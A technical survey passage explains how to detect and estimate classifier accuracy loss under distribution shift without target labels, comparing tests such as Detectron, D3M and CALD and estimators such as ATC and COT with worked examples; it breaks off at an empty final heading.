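# Diagnosing neural network failures under distribution shift without labelled target data

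## What can be learned about errors without target labels

A neural network classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers train it on labelled examples and measure its accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly, on labelled examples held back from training. This measurement estimates its accuracy on new inputs from the same distribution, but accuracy tends to fall when the inputs come from a different one, a change called distribution shift. Diagnosing a network under distribution shift means finding out how accurate it is on the changed inputs, which ones it gets wrong, and why.

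Anyone with correct labels for the changed inputs could count the errors. But labelling takes money and time, and Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) note in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this burden is greatest where the inputs keep changing. The network also outputs a class for every input, however strange, without any warning.

Suppose that a company has trained a network to name the object in a photograph and now runs it on drawings. The company can run the network on any image, but it has labels only for the photographs. These labelled photographs are the source data, and the ones held out of training to check the network are the validation set. The unlabelled drawings are the target data. Researchers can stage this case with DomainNet, a public collection of about 600,000 images in 345 classes and six visual styles. For example, *Where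 are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) used DomainNet's "Real" images as the source data and other image types as the shifted data.

Garg and colleagues also assume access to a network, validation data from the source, and unlabelled inputs from the target. Some methods require more, such as several networks trained for the same task, or labelled data from a few other targets to learn how changes in the inputs reduce accuracy. Garg and colleagues exclude labelled data from other targets because a developer may not know before deployment which targets would be relevant.

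### What a diagnosis may be asked to find

The easiest thing to find out is whether the data have shifted, since this only requires comparing source inputs with target inputs, such as photographs with drawings. It is harder to tell whether the shift does harm. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) point out in *Failing Loudly* that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign. A test that compares only inputs detects harmless changes as well as harmful ones. For this reason, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), who monitor networks for tabular data in *When to Trust a PFN*, expect such tests to raise false alarms.

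If there is harm, the company will want to know how much accuracy the network has lost and which predictions are wrong. Researchers call the first task label-free accuracy estimation and the second failure prediction. A method can do one without doing the other. If the network is right on 70 of 100 drawings, an accuracy estimate of 70% is exact, but it doesn't show which 30 drawings a person should check. A score that ranks the 30 wrong predictions below the 70 right ones shows which drawings to check first, but the ranking alone doesn't show how many are wrong.

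A list of wrong predictions doesn't explain the errors. They may cluster in a slice, a group of inputs with a describable property, such as pencil sketches without shading. The cluster may have a cause, such as the network relying on fur texture, which pencil sketches lack. A company with five candidate networks may only need to rank them by how much accuracy they will lose on drawings, without knowing the percentages.

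### Kinds of shift

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, and $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the source and target distributions. Shifts are usually classified by which part of the joint distribution of $x$ and $y$ stays fixed.

| Shift | What stays fixed | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the right label for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$ | the inputs, $p(x)$ | Drawings replace photographs, and a drawn dog still counts as a dog |
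| Label shift | the look of each class, $p(x \mid y)$ | the class proportions, $p(y)$ | The photographs are of the same sort, but cats rise from a tenth of them to half |
| Concept shift | the inputs, $p(x)$ | the right label for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$ | The company decides that toy dogs now belong under "toy" |
| Subpopulation shift | the list of classes | the kinds of thing within a class | The network learned "dog" from terriers and spaniels and now receives huskies |

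*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) relates the first two rows of the table to causal direction. Covariate shift is typical when the input causes the label, and label shift when the label causes the input. For example, pneumonia causes the signs on a lung X-ray, so a pandemic that makes pneumonia more common changes the class proportions, while each class looks much as before. The table's definition of concept shift follows *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026), which requires the input distribution to stay fixed. Looser usage allows it to change as well.

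If one knows that a shift is a pure covariate shift or a pure label shift, the labelled source data are enough to estimate the error of a classifier $f$ on the target. The method is to count each source error with a weight that reflects how much more common such a case is in the target:

$$\text{covariate shift:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s}\!\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]\right] \qquad\qquad \text{label shift:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s}\!\left[\frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]\right]$$

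Here $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over source data, and $\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]$ equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Estimating the target error under label shift requires the target's class proportions, which can be recovered from unlabelled inputs if the classes look different enough from one another. Under covariate shift, it requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source. This condition fails when the source has only photographs and the target includes drawings, because reweighting photographs cannot produce a drawing. It also fails when the target includes breeds that were absent from training.

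Real shifts also rarely involve only one kind of change. Of the eight image tasks that Roschewitz and colleagues assembled, four, including DomainNet, combine a change in class proportions with another change, such as a new scanner or location.

### Why no method can work for every shift

A network might assign 100 drawings of a few strokes each to the class "dog", when the right label depends on what the artist intended. The artists could have meant a dog in 90 of these drawings, or a dog in 40 and a wolf in 60. A label-free accuracy estimate uses only the network, the validation photographs and the drawings, which are identical in both cases, so the estimate is also the same. An estimate of 90% is correct in the first case and 50 points too high in the second. An estimate of 65% has the smallest worst-case error, but it is off by 25 points in both cases.

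Garg and colleagues give the general version. Suppose we know the source distribution $p_s(x, y)$ and the distribution of target inputs $p_t(x)$ exactly, as if from unlimited data. We can then determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if this knowledge and our assumptions about the shift allow only one possible $p_t(y \mid x)$, the distribution of labels given a target input.

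If $p_t(y \mid x)$ can be determined from the available data, so can the target error of every classifier. The converse also holds. In a problem with classes 0 and 1, if two different versions of $p_t(y \mid x)$ both fit the data, consider a classifier that outputs 0 wherever the first version makes class 1 more likely than the second does, and 1 wherever it makes class 1 less likely. Its error is strictly higher under the first version, but the data can't show which version is correct. Estimating accuracy for every classifier is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier for the target.

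A method suited to one kind of shift can therefore fail on another, even when only two kinds are possible. An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose every cat or dog in a set of pictures is either round-faced or long-nosed, and the network outputs "cat" for round faces and "dog" for long noses. Among 1,000 validation photographs, all 500 cats and 100 of the 500 dogs are round-faced, so the accuracy is 90%. In the target, 900 of 1,000 images are round-faced.

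- If this is covariate shift, a round-faced image is a cat as often as before, five times in six. The network is then right on 750 round faces and all 100 long noses, an accuracy of 85%.
- If it is label shift, each class looks as it did and only the proportions moved. A target with 875 cats and 125 dogs, 25 of them round-faced, yields the same 900 round faces. The accuracy is then 97.5%.

Garg and colleagues make the same point with two bell curves in place of the two looks. They claim in their appendix that the covariate-shift and label-shift answers differ for every classifier. This is slightly too strong, because the last step of the derivation contains a sign error. The answers coincide when the source classes are equally common and the classifier's threshold is halfway between them. The corollary still holds because it needs only one case where the answers differ.

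The result rules out a method that works for arbitrary classifiers without any assumptions, but a method can still work for particular networks under particular shifts. Garg and colleagues also propose such a method, average thresholded confidence, which uses validation data to set a cut-off on the network's confidence. They prove that its estimate converges to the correct value for a simple family of shifts.

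Target inputs can sometimes refute an assumption about the shift. Under label shift, each class looks the same as it did in the source, so the target inputs must be a mixture of the source classes. Drawings are visibly not a mixture of photographs, which rules out label shift. Confirming an assumption is harder because it would require the missing labels. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), which estimates target error under covariate shift, acknowledges that observed data cannot directly test whether the shift is a covariate shift. In the running example, this assumption would not help much even if it were true. A drawing of a dog still has the label "dog", but photographs carry no information about which drawings are of dogs.

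Later work finds the same limit in other settings. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) studies shifts in which inputs and labels change together, and shows that different shifts can produce exactly the same target inputs. Even unlimited unlabelled data cannot distinguish such shifts, and a penalty term that favours one solution adds no information about which is correct. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concerns classifiers that output a set of candidate classes guaranteed to contain the right one at a stated rate. It proves that no such guarantee can be both valid and useful for every class of an unlabelled target unless something restricts how labels depend on inputs.

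### Confidence and calibration

Many label-free methods start from the network's output. For each input, the network computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The largest probability is the network's confidence in its prediction.

A network is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of its predictions with confidence 0.8 are correct. Calibration differs from accuracy. As Moreo notes, a perfectly calibrated classifier will be wrong 40% of the time on inputs to which it gives a 0.60 probability of belonging to a class. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

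The standard repair is temperature scaling, which *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) describes as still the most widely used correction after training. It divides all logits $z$ by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat{p} = \operatorname{softmax}(z/T)$$

One chooses the $T$ that makes the validation labels most probable. A larger $T$ lowers confidence. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67 at $T=1$ and 0.51 at $T=2$. The predicted class never changes, because dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in order.

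Temperature scaling works well on source data. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that it cut the calibration error of ConvNeXt, a recent image network, from 0.094 to 0.016 on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. They then corrupted the images at five levels of severity. At the two most severe levels, temperature scaling raised the calibration error of EVA, another recent network, by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no correction.

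This is likely because these recent networks are underconfident on source data, so the correction raises their confidence, which becomes excessive when the shift lowers their accuracy. Older networks such as ResNet start out overconfident and become more so as the shift grows. The correction that the target needs therefore can't be inferred from the one that suits the validation set alone.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 networks on their eight tasks to look for corrections that still work under realistic shifts. For single networks, the most reliable step was to add a small set of unrelated images, pictures of textures, to the data used to fit the correction. A set about a tenth the size of the validation set worked well for most tasks. Adding the images improved calibration on the shifted data but often worsened it on the source data. It did not help when they averaged the outputs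 of several networks.

If a model were calibrated on the target data, its average confidence would equal its accuracy, so accuracy could be estimated without labels. Garg and colleagues tested this estimate on 200 ImageNet classes under a range of shifts, including artistic renditions of the objects. Average confidence differed from true accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points, and by 8.6 after temperature scaling on source data.

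Moreo proves that, for two-class problems, a perfect calibrator can be used to build a perfect accuracy predictor, and vice versa. With a calibrator that is perfect on any unlabelled set, one can split the target inputs by predicted class, calibrate each part separately, and average the probabilities that the predictions are correct over all inputs to get the accuracy. With a perfect accuracy predictor, one can recover the share of positives among inputs with the same score, which is their calibrated probability. Calibrating on an unlabelled target is therefore no easier than estimating accuracy there, and the impossibility result applies to both.

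### Two measures of an accuracy estimate

To test a label-free method, researchers run it on benchmark targets whose labels they withhold from the method, then compute its mean absolute error, the average gap in percentage points between estimated and true accuracy. If a method estimates 80%, 60% and 50% on three targets where the true accuracies are 78%, 66% and 49%, the gaps are 2, 6 and 1, and the mean absolute error is 3. This error may not carry over to shifts that differ from those in the benchmark. In Garg and colleagues' experiments on Living-17, a set of 17 classes of living things, average thresholded confidence had an error of 4.2 points when the target contained the same subpopulations as the source and 11.4 when it contained new ones. Every method in their comparison did worse on new subpopulations.

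Rank correlation concerns order alone. Spearman's version ranks the models by the score and by true accuracy, takes the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each of $n$ models, and, when there are no ties, computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, is 1 when a score ranks the models in the correct order and −1 when it reverses that order. If the score swaps two neighbours among five models and gets the rest right, $\rho$ is 0.9. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026), which predicts performance from a network's internal structure, uses $\rho$ as its main measure and reports mean absolute error only for methods that output an accuracy.

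A method can do well on rank correlation and badly on mean absolute error, or the reverse. A method that overestimates every network's accuracy by exactly 10 points has a rank correlation of 1 and a mean absolute error of 10. It would pick the right network for the drawings but underestimate that network's error rate by 10 points. If five networks have true accuracies between 69% and 71%, a method that outputs 70% for all of them has an error of at most one point but gives no basis for choosing between them.

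## Testing whether a shift is harming the model

A test for harmful shift should raise an alarm when a deployed network's accuracy has fallen on new images, but not when the images have changed without doing harm. It takes a batch of unlabelled target inputs, usually between ten and a few hundred, and returns a yes or a no. Researchers judge these tests by their detection rate, which is the share of harmful batches that raise an alarm, and by their false-alarm rate. The user sets the false-alarm rate in advance, typically at 5% or 10%, but this level applies only to batches with no shift. The rate of alarms on harmless shifts is harder to control.

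### Comparing the network's outputs on source and target

The older approach is a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. These tests work well on single numbers but lose power on images, which consist of thousands of numbers, so Rabanser and colleagues reduced each input to a short list of numbers before testing. The output of a classifier trained on the source data worked best among the reductions they compared. Lipton, Wang and Smola had proposed this in 2018 for label shift, calling it black box shift detection, and Rabanser and colleagues found that it also worked on other kinds of shift.

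The first step is to run the validation photographs and the target images through the network and record the probability it gives each class for each image. For each class, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of these probabilities on the validation and target images, and converts it into a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if nothing had shifted. With many classes, some p-values will be small by luck, so the overall test detects a shift only if the smallest of the $K$ p-values is below $\alpha/K$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen false-alarm rate. For the 345 classes of DomainNet and a rate of 5%, the cut-off is about 0.00014.

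An example with invented numbers shows why a two-sample test is not a test for harm. Suppose that half the source photographs show daylight scenes, 40% show interiors and 10% show night scenes, and that the network errs on 4% of the daylight scenes and interiors but on 40% of the night scenes. Its overall error is 7.6%. If 30 points of the mix move from daylight to interiors, the error stays at 7.6%. If the same 30 points move from daylight to night, it rises to 18.4%. The shifts are equally large, and both change the network's outputs, since interiors, for example, contain more chairs and fewer cars. A two-sample test could therefore detect either shift, although only the second raises the error.

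In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen and colleagues derive the general formula, which weights source errors much as the estimates for covariate and label shift do. Given overlap, the fall in the accuracy of a network $f$ is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_s\big[(r(x,y)-1)\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]\big], \qquad r(x,y)=\frac{p_t(x,y)}{p_s(x,y)}$$

A shift changes accuracy only if it makes the cases the network gets wrong more or less common, while a two-sample test responds to any change in the mix of cases.

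In one experiment, a network predicted who had a high income, and the data shifted towards women, fewer of whom had high incomes. The network's accuracy rose by 9.4 points, but the test on class probabilities raised an alarm in every trial.

Rabanser and colleagues suggested a check for whether a shift is harmful. They train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, then have a person label the inputs it most confidently assigns to the target. If the network does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. However, the check needs labels, and because it picks the inputs least like the source, the network's accuracy on them may be lower than its accuracy on the target as a whole.

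### Training classifiers to disagree

Newer tests use the fact that many different classifiers can fit the source data about equally well. These classifiers must mostly give the same predictions as the network on inputs that resemble the source data, but their predictions can differ on unfamiliar inputs, where the source data do not determine the right answer.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan turned this into a test called Detectron in *A learning based hypothesis test for harmful covariate shift* (2023). Detectron trains a small group of classifiers to agree with the network on the source data and to disagree with it on the target batch. For a target input $x$ to which the network assigns class $\hat y$ out of $C$ classes, the training minimises

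$$\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq \hat y} -\log q(c \mid x)$$

where $q(c \mid x)$ is the new classifier's probability for class $c$. This moves probability away from the network's answer and spreads it over the other classes. If the new classifiers manage to disagree with the network much more often on the target batch than on held-out source data, the alarm sounds.

Detectron's drawback is that it has to train networks whenever a new batch arrives, which requires access to the original training data. A hospital may be unable to keep patient records next to a deployed model for that purpose.

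### D3M, step by step

Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), from Nguyen, Shui and colleagues' *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (2025), avoids both requirements. It obtains the rivals by sampling instead of training.

1. **Train.** The network's last layer outputs a bell curve for each logit, with a mean and a variance, instead of a single number. The network's prediction $\bar y_i$ for input $i$ is the class with the highest softmax probability, averaged over draws from these curves.
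2. **Calibrate.** One draws a batch of $m$ validation inputs with replacement. For each of 5,000 rivals, one draws a set of logits for every input, applies the softmax, and picks a class $\hat y_i$ at random according to the resulting probabilities. A rival's disagreement rate is the share of the $m$ inputs on which $\hat y_i \neq \bar y_i$, and the batch's score is the highest rate among the rivals. Repeating this for 1,000 batches shows how high the score goes when nothing has shifted.
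3. **Deploy.** One computes the same score for $m$ unlabelled target inputs. The alarm sounds if it reaches the level that only a share $\alpha$ of the validation batches reached.

For example, suppose each batch has 20 inputs, $\alpha$ is 10%, and 900 of the 1,000 validation batches score below 0.45. If some rival disagrees with the network on 11 of the 20 inputs in a target batch, that batch scores 0.55 and sets off the alarm. The validation scores can be computed without labels, and after calibration the monitor only needs forward passes through the network.

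The sampled rivals are weaker than Detectron's. D3M draws the logits separately for each input, so a rival's predictions are independent guesses that need not form a coherent classifier. When the softmax has no temperature adjustment, the chance that a guess differs from the network's prediction is exactly one minus the network's confidence. D3M then amounts to a test for a fall in confidence, and it would miss a network that is confidently wrong on the target. All the experiments ran D3M without the adjustment except the one on tissue slides, which used a temperature of 2.

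### How well D3M detects harm

Nguyen and colleagues used three public datasets on which networks are known to lose accuracy. The first is a tabular heart-disease dataset, with source patients from Cleveland and Hungary and target patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The second, CIFAR-10.1, is a newer collection of 2,000 small photographs made to resemble the CIFAR-10 set. The third, Camelyon17, contains slides of lymph-node tissue from different hospitals. The table gives detection rates in percent, by batch size, at a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

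| Target | Class-probability test, 50 inputs | Detectron, 10 | Detectron, 50 | D3M, 10 | D3M, 50 | D3M, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 46 | 24 | 82 | 38 | 69 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12 | 37 | 83 | 40 | 74 | 99 |
| Camelyon17 | 87 | 97 | 96 | 89 | 99 | 100 |

D3M comes close to Detectron with much less work at deployment, but its results vary more. On batches of 50 heart patients, the standard deviation across runs was 33 points. The averages also favour D3M because they include only runs whose false-alarm rate on unshifted data stayed below 10%. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the procedure until they had ten such runs. A user could also discard bad runs, since this check needs only source data. But the researchers chose D3M's settings for their detection rate on the shifted data, which a user cannot do without a known harmful shift. They acknowledge that D3M is sensitive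 to these settings.

All three targets are harmful, so a test that flags any shift would also do well on them. The evidence on harmless shifts comes from a network that predicts death within 14 days, using hospital records of more than 200,000 patients. The network was trained on admissions before mid-2017 and lost little or no performance up to 2021. D3M rarely raised an alarm over this period. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues note on their project page that tests based on the distance between distributions flagged the drift heavily. When they instead trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients over 85, performance fell and D3M raised an alarm more often as the share of older patients grew. This is encouraging, but it covers only one harmless shift.

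### What D3M's theorems cover

The theorems apply to an idealised version of D3M that searches all classifiers whose source error is no higher than the network's. They assume two classes and no concept shift. Under their definition, a shift is deteriorating if at least one of these classifiers disagrees with the network more often on the target data than on the source data.

This definition covers more than a loss of accuracy. A network may happen to be right about pencil sketches that equally good networks get wrong. Disagreement then rises although accuracy doesn't fall, and the theorems count the shift as harmful, so their limit on false alarms doesn't apply.

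A lemma in the appendix is meant to close this gap by showing that a large enough rise in disagreement implies a loss of accuracy. It requires a rise of at least $2(\kappa+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the source error and $\kappa$ bounds the total variation distance between source and target, which is the largest difference in probability that the two give to any set of inputs. The inputs on which two classifiers disagree are such a set, so disagreement can't rise by more than $\kappa$. The condition is therefore never met when there is a shift, and the lemma doesn't prove the implication. The converse holds if the right labelling is among the rivals considered, because when accuracy falls, that labelling disagrees with the network more often than before.

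Even so, D3M can miss a real loss, because it compares only the highest disagreement rates. Suppose the network errs on 20% of source inputs and a rival errs on a different 20%. With two classes, they disagree on 40% of the source. If the network's error rises to 30% on the target but no rival disagrees with it on more than 35% of inputs there, the highest rate has fallen and D3M raises no alarm. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in such cases the detection rate is at most on the order of the false-alarm rate, however large the batch. The remedy is a more accurate network, because it leaves fewer rivals and less disagreement on the source.

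When the highest rate rises, the idealised test detects the rise given enough inputs. The number of inputs required grows with $1/(\xi-2\epsilon)^2$, where $\xi$ is the largest rise in disagreement for any single rival and $\epsilon$ is the source error. If the source error is 10%, detecting a rise of 40 percentage points takes about a quarter as many inputs as detecting a rise of 30.

By the impossibility argument, none of these tests can detect concept shift, because it leaves the inputs and every rival model's answers unchanged.

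### A test for tabular foundation models

Detectron and D3M are designed for networks trained for one task, whereas TabPFN and TabICL are pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. These pretrained models take the labelled source rows as part of their input and classify new rows in a single pass, without training on the task. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen and colleagues adapt forced disagreement to these models in a test called Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement (CALD).

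CALD sets aside some labelled source rows as an anchor. It then trains the model's final layers for 50 steps to predict the anchor labels correctly while disagreeing with the model's original predictions on the new batch. The score is the loss on the anchor after this training. The loss stays high if the batch resembles the source, because the two aims conflict, and drops if the batch is far from the source, because the model can meet both. CALD raises an alarm when the loss is lower than it was for nearly all of 50 validation batches.

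Without any shift, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha + 1/51$, or about 7% for an $\alpha$ of 5%. A further theorem shows that the loss is lower on average when the shift is severe enough. The theorem's condition did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where it was estimated, but direct measurements showed a weaker conflict between the two aims on shifted data in nine of the ten.

They tested CALD on 14 shifts, after encoding images and text as rows of numbers. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, the smallest fall they could distinguish from chance with their sample size. The table shows the percentage of batches of 128 inputs on which each test raised an alarm, with $\alpha$ at 5%. A good test has low numbers in the first seven rows and high numbers in the rest.

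| Shift | Data | Accuracy change (points) | Class-probability test | Confidence test | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | table | +9.4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Diabetes Readmission | table | +2.3 | 60 | 36 | 92 | 100 |
| Amazon Reviews | text | −1.5 | 25 | 22 | 8 | 13 |
| Credit Default | table | −2.8 | 24 | 45 | 100 | 24 |
| Folktables Income | table | −3.1 | 29 | 47 | 2 | 58 |
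| Bank Marketing | table | −4.4 | 98 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| CelebA | images | −4.5 | 36 | 37 | 73 | 3 |
| CivilComments | text | −7.4 | 61 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Camelyon17 | images | −8.9 | 94 | 97 | 19 | 100 |
| Waterbirds | images | −11.6 | 88 | 100 | 46 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | images | −12.4 | 89 | 96 | 100 | 99 |
| Heart disease | table | −15.6 | 81 | 74 | 71 | 71 |
| PACS | images | −27.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
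| Covertype | table | −83.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With TabICL, CALD raises an alarm on 95% of harmful batches and 43% of harmless ones, averaged over the rows. The simple confidence test flags 95% and 55%, so CALD detects the same share of harmful batches with modestly fewer false alarms. With TabPFN, CALD averages 77% and 53%, which is worse than the class-probability test's 88% and 53%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that TabPFN's final layers, about a tenth the size of TabICL's, are too small to detect shifts that affect only some subgroups. The CALD figures use a learning rate chosen for each dataset using known shifted data, though a fixed rate gave similar detection on average.

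Some of the false alarms depend on the threshold for harm. Bank Marketing counts as harmless despite a 4.4-point loss in accuracy, which a bank might well want to know about. The alarms on Diabetes Readmission are harder to excuse because accuracy rose. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such errors to the formula for $\Delta$, in which the anchor loss responds to changes across all inputs, while harm depends only on the inputs the model gets wrong. On synthetic data, CALD raised no alarm for a small harmless displacement of the inputs but did for larger harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude pure label shift, concept shift, classes absent from training, adversarial inputs and engineering errors from its scope.

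### What an alarm tells the user

If one of these tests raises an alarm on a batch of drawings, the company has reason to suspect that the network is doing worse on them than on photographs. It can't tell from the test whether accuracy has fallen by five points or fifty, because neither a disagreement rate nor an anchor loss converts into an accuracy. It also can't tell which drawings the network got wrong, or why.

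The right response to a shift depends on its cause. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) give the example of an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. If the images shift because the airport is new, the model needs more training data, but if they shift because the camera is worn, the camera needs replacing. A single alarm on the images cannot distinguish these causes, so Hindy, Luo and colleagues monitor the images and the model's outputs separately. A new airport changes both, while a worn camera should change only the images. This method works when the user has thought of the likely causes in advance.

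## Estimating target accuracy from held-out validation data

The company still needs to know how accurate the network is on the drawings. Several methods estimate this without further training, using the network's outputs on the drawings and on the validation photographs. They differ in how they use the validation set to correct the outputs.

This example uses ten validation photographs and ten drawings, with invented confidences, to show how each method works. The network classified 8 of the 10 photographs correctly.

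| Inputs | Confidence, from highest to lowest | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | .99 .97 .95 .93 .90 .85 .80 .72 .65 .55 | .831 |
| Drawings | .98 .92 .88 .81 .75 .71 .66 .60 .58 .52 | .741 |

### Averaging the confidences

The simplest estimate is the average confidence on the target. If $p_j(x_i)$ is the network's probability for class $j$ on target input $x_i$, then

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{AC}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j p_j(x_i)$$

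This gives 74% for the drawings, which is correct if the network is calibrated on them. There is reason to doubt that it is, because the network was overconfident even on the photographs, where its mean confidence was 83% and its accuracy was 80%.

Difference of confidences (DoC), which Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, corrects for this gap. It starts from the validation accuracy and subtracts the fall in mean confidence between source and target:

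$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{DoC}}=\text{acc}_{\text{val}}-\left(\overline{\text{conf}}_{\text{val}}-\overline{\text{conf}}_{\text{target}}\right)$$

Confidence fell by 9 points, so the estimated accuracy is 80 − 9 = 71%. DoC is correct only if accuracy falls by as many points as confidence does. Some later papers, including one by Garg and colleagues, print the formula with the sign reversed, so that a fall in confidence would raise the estimated accuracy.

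The two methods give the same estimate if temperature scaling makes mean confidence equal to accuracy on the validation set. It usually comes close, which is why their errors in the experiments below are often within a point of each other.

Guillory and colleagues also fitted a line to predict the drop in accuracy from the drop in confidence. Fitting it requires labelled data from other shifted datasets, which the company doesn't have.

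### Counting the inputs above a cut-off

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, counts inputs instead of averaging their confidences.

1. On the validation set, find the cut-off $t$ at which the share of inputs with confidence below $t$ equals the share the network got wrong.
2. On the target, take the share of inputs with confidence of at least $t$ as the estimated accuracy.

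With a score $s(x)$ for each input, the two steps are

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{val}}\mathbb{1}[s(x)<t]=\text{err}_{\text{val}},\qquad \widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{ATC}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{target}}\mathbb{1}[s(x)\ge t]$$

where $m$ is the number of validation inputs. The score can be the confidence or the negative entropy, $\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, which uses the probabilities of all classes and is highest when one class has nearly all the probability.

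In the example, the network got two of the ten photographs wrong. Two photographs, those at .65 and .55, fall below a cut-off of .70. Four of the ten drawings also fall below .70, so the estimated accuracy on the drawings is 60%.

ATC gives a lower estimate than the other two methods because it doesn't count inputs just below the cut-off. A drawing with a confidence of .66 counts as two-thirds of a correct answer in the average confidence, but as nothing in the ATC estimate. The seventh and eighth photographs had confidences of .80 and .72, while the seventh and eighth drawings have .66 and .60. These falls lower the mean by only 2.6 points, but both cross the cut-off, so they lower the ATC estimate by 20 points. A fall from .99 to .75 would lower the mean by 2.4 points and leave the ATC estimate unchanged.

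ATC only requires that the number of inputs below the cut-off still matches the number of errors after the shift, so the cut-off doesn't have to separate right answers from wrong ones. If the two misclassified photographs were those at .95 and .72, the estimate would still be 60%.

Garg and colleagues analysed a simple two-class case in which this holds. Each input has a reliable cue, such as an animal's outline, and an unreliable cue that usually goes with the class, such as a grassy background for dogs. The network relies on both and errs only when the background is misleading and the outline is too unclear to compensate. Suppose that 10% of the photographs have misleading backgrounds and the network gets half of those wrong, an error rate of 5%. ATC sets the cut-off so that 5% of the photographs are below it, and all of these have misleading backgrounds, because the other photographs get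 higher confidences. If the share of misleading backgrounds rises to 40% in the target, the error rate and the share of photographs below the cut-off both rise to 20%.

The estimate is correct here because only the mix of backgrounds changes. If the clearest outlines also disappear from the target, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

### Using the predicted class proportions

The three methods so far ignore which classes the network predicts, but these predictions can reveal errors that don't show up in its confidences. Suppose the example has two classes, cat and dog, equally common among the photographs, and the network calls all ten drawings dogs. If half the drawings show cats, the network is wrong on five of them, however confident it is.

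*Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) defines pseudo-label shift as the gap between the predicted and true class proportions. The true error can't be smaller than this gap. In the paper's experiments on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, average confidence was furthest from the true accuracy when the gap was large.

Measuring the gap requires the target's true class proportions, which are unknown. Lu and colleagues assume that they equal the source's. Their method, confidence optimal transport (COT), gives every target input a label so that the labels as a whole match the source proportions. Among all such assignments $\sigma$, it picks the one with the highest average probability for the assigned labels, and this average is the estimated accuracy:

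$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{COT}}=\max_{\sigma}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_{\sigma(i)}(x_i)$$

Lu and colleagues state this as an optimal transport problem, which means moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. The cost of giving an input a label is one minus the network's probability for that label. Without the constraint on proportions, every input would keep its predicted class, and the result would be the average confidence. COT's accuracy estimate is therefore never higher than average confidence.

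In the example, COT has to label five of the drawings as cats. It chooses the five about which the network is least confident, from .71 down to .52, because relabelling these lowers the average probability least. Their probabilities for "cat" are .29, .34, .40, .42 and .48. Averaging these with the confidences of the five drawings that are still labelled as dogs gives an estimated accuracy of 63%.

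Lu and colleagues introduced a variant, COTT, that combines this assignment with ATC's cut-off, because a few very high costs can distort the mean. COTT chooses the cut-off so that the share of validation inputs with higher costs equals the validation error, and then estimates the target error as the share of target inputs above it. If the network called five photographs cats and five dogs, the photographs keep their predicted classes, and .30 is a suitable cut-off. The five relabelled drawings all have costs above .30 and the other five have lower costs, so the estimated error is 50%.

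| Method | Estimated accuracy on the drawings |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 74% |
| DoC | 71% |
| ATC | 60% |
| COT | 63% |
| COTT | 50% |

If half the drawings show cats, COTT's accuracy estimate is exactly right and COT's is 13 points too high. Lu and colleagues prove that COT's estimated error is at least half the pseudo-label shift when the class proportions haven't changed. Here, that only guarantees an estimated error of at least 25%, while the true error is 50%. If all ten drawings show dogs, the network is right every time, and COTT's estimate is 50 points too low.

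### How far the estimates were from the truth

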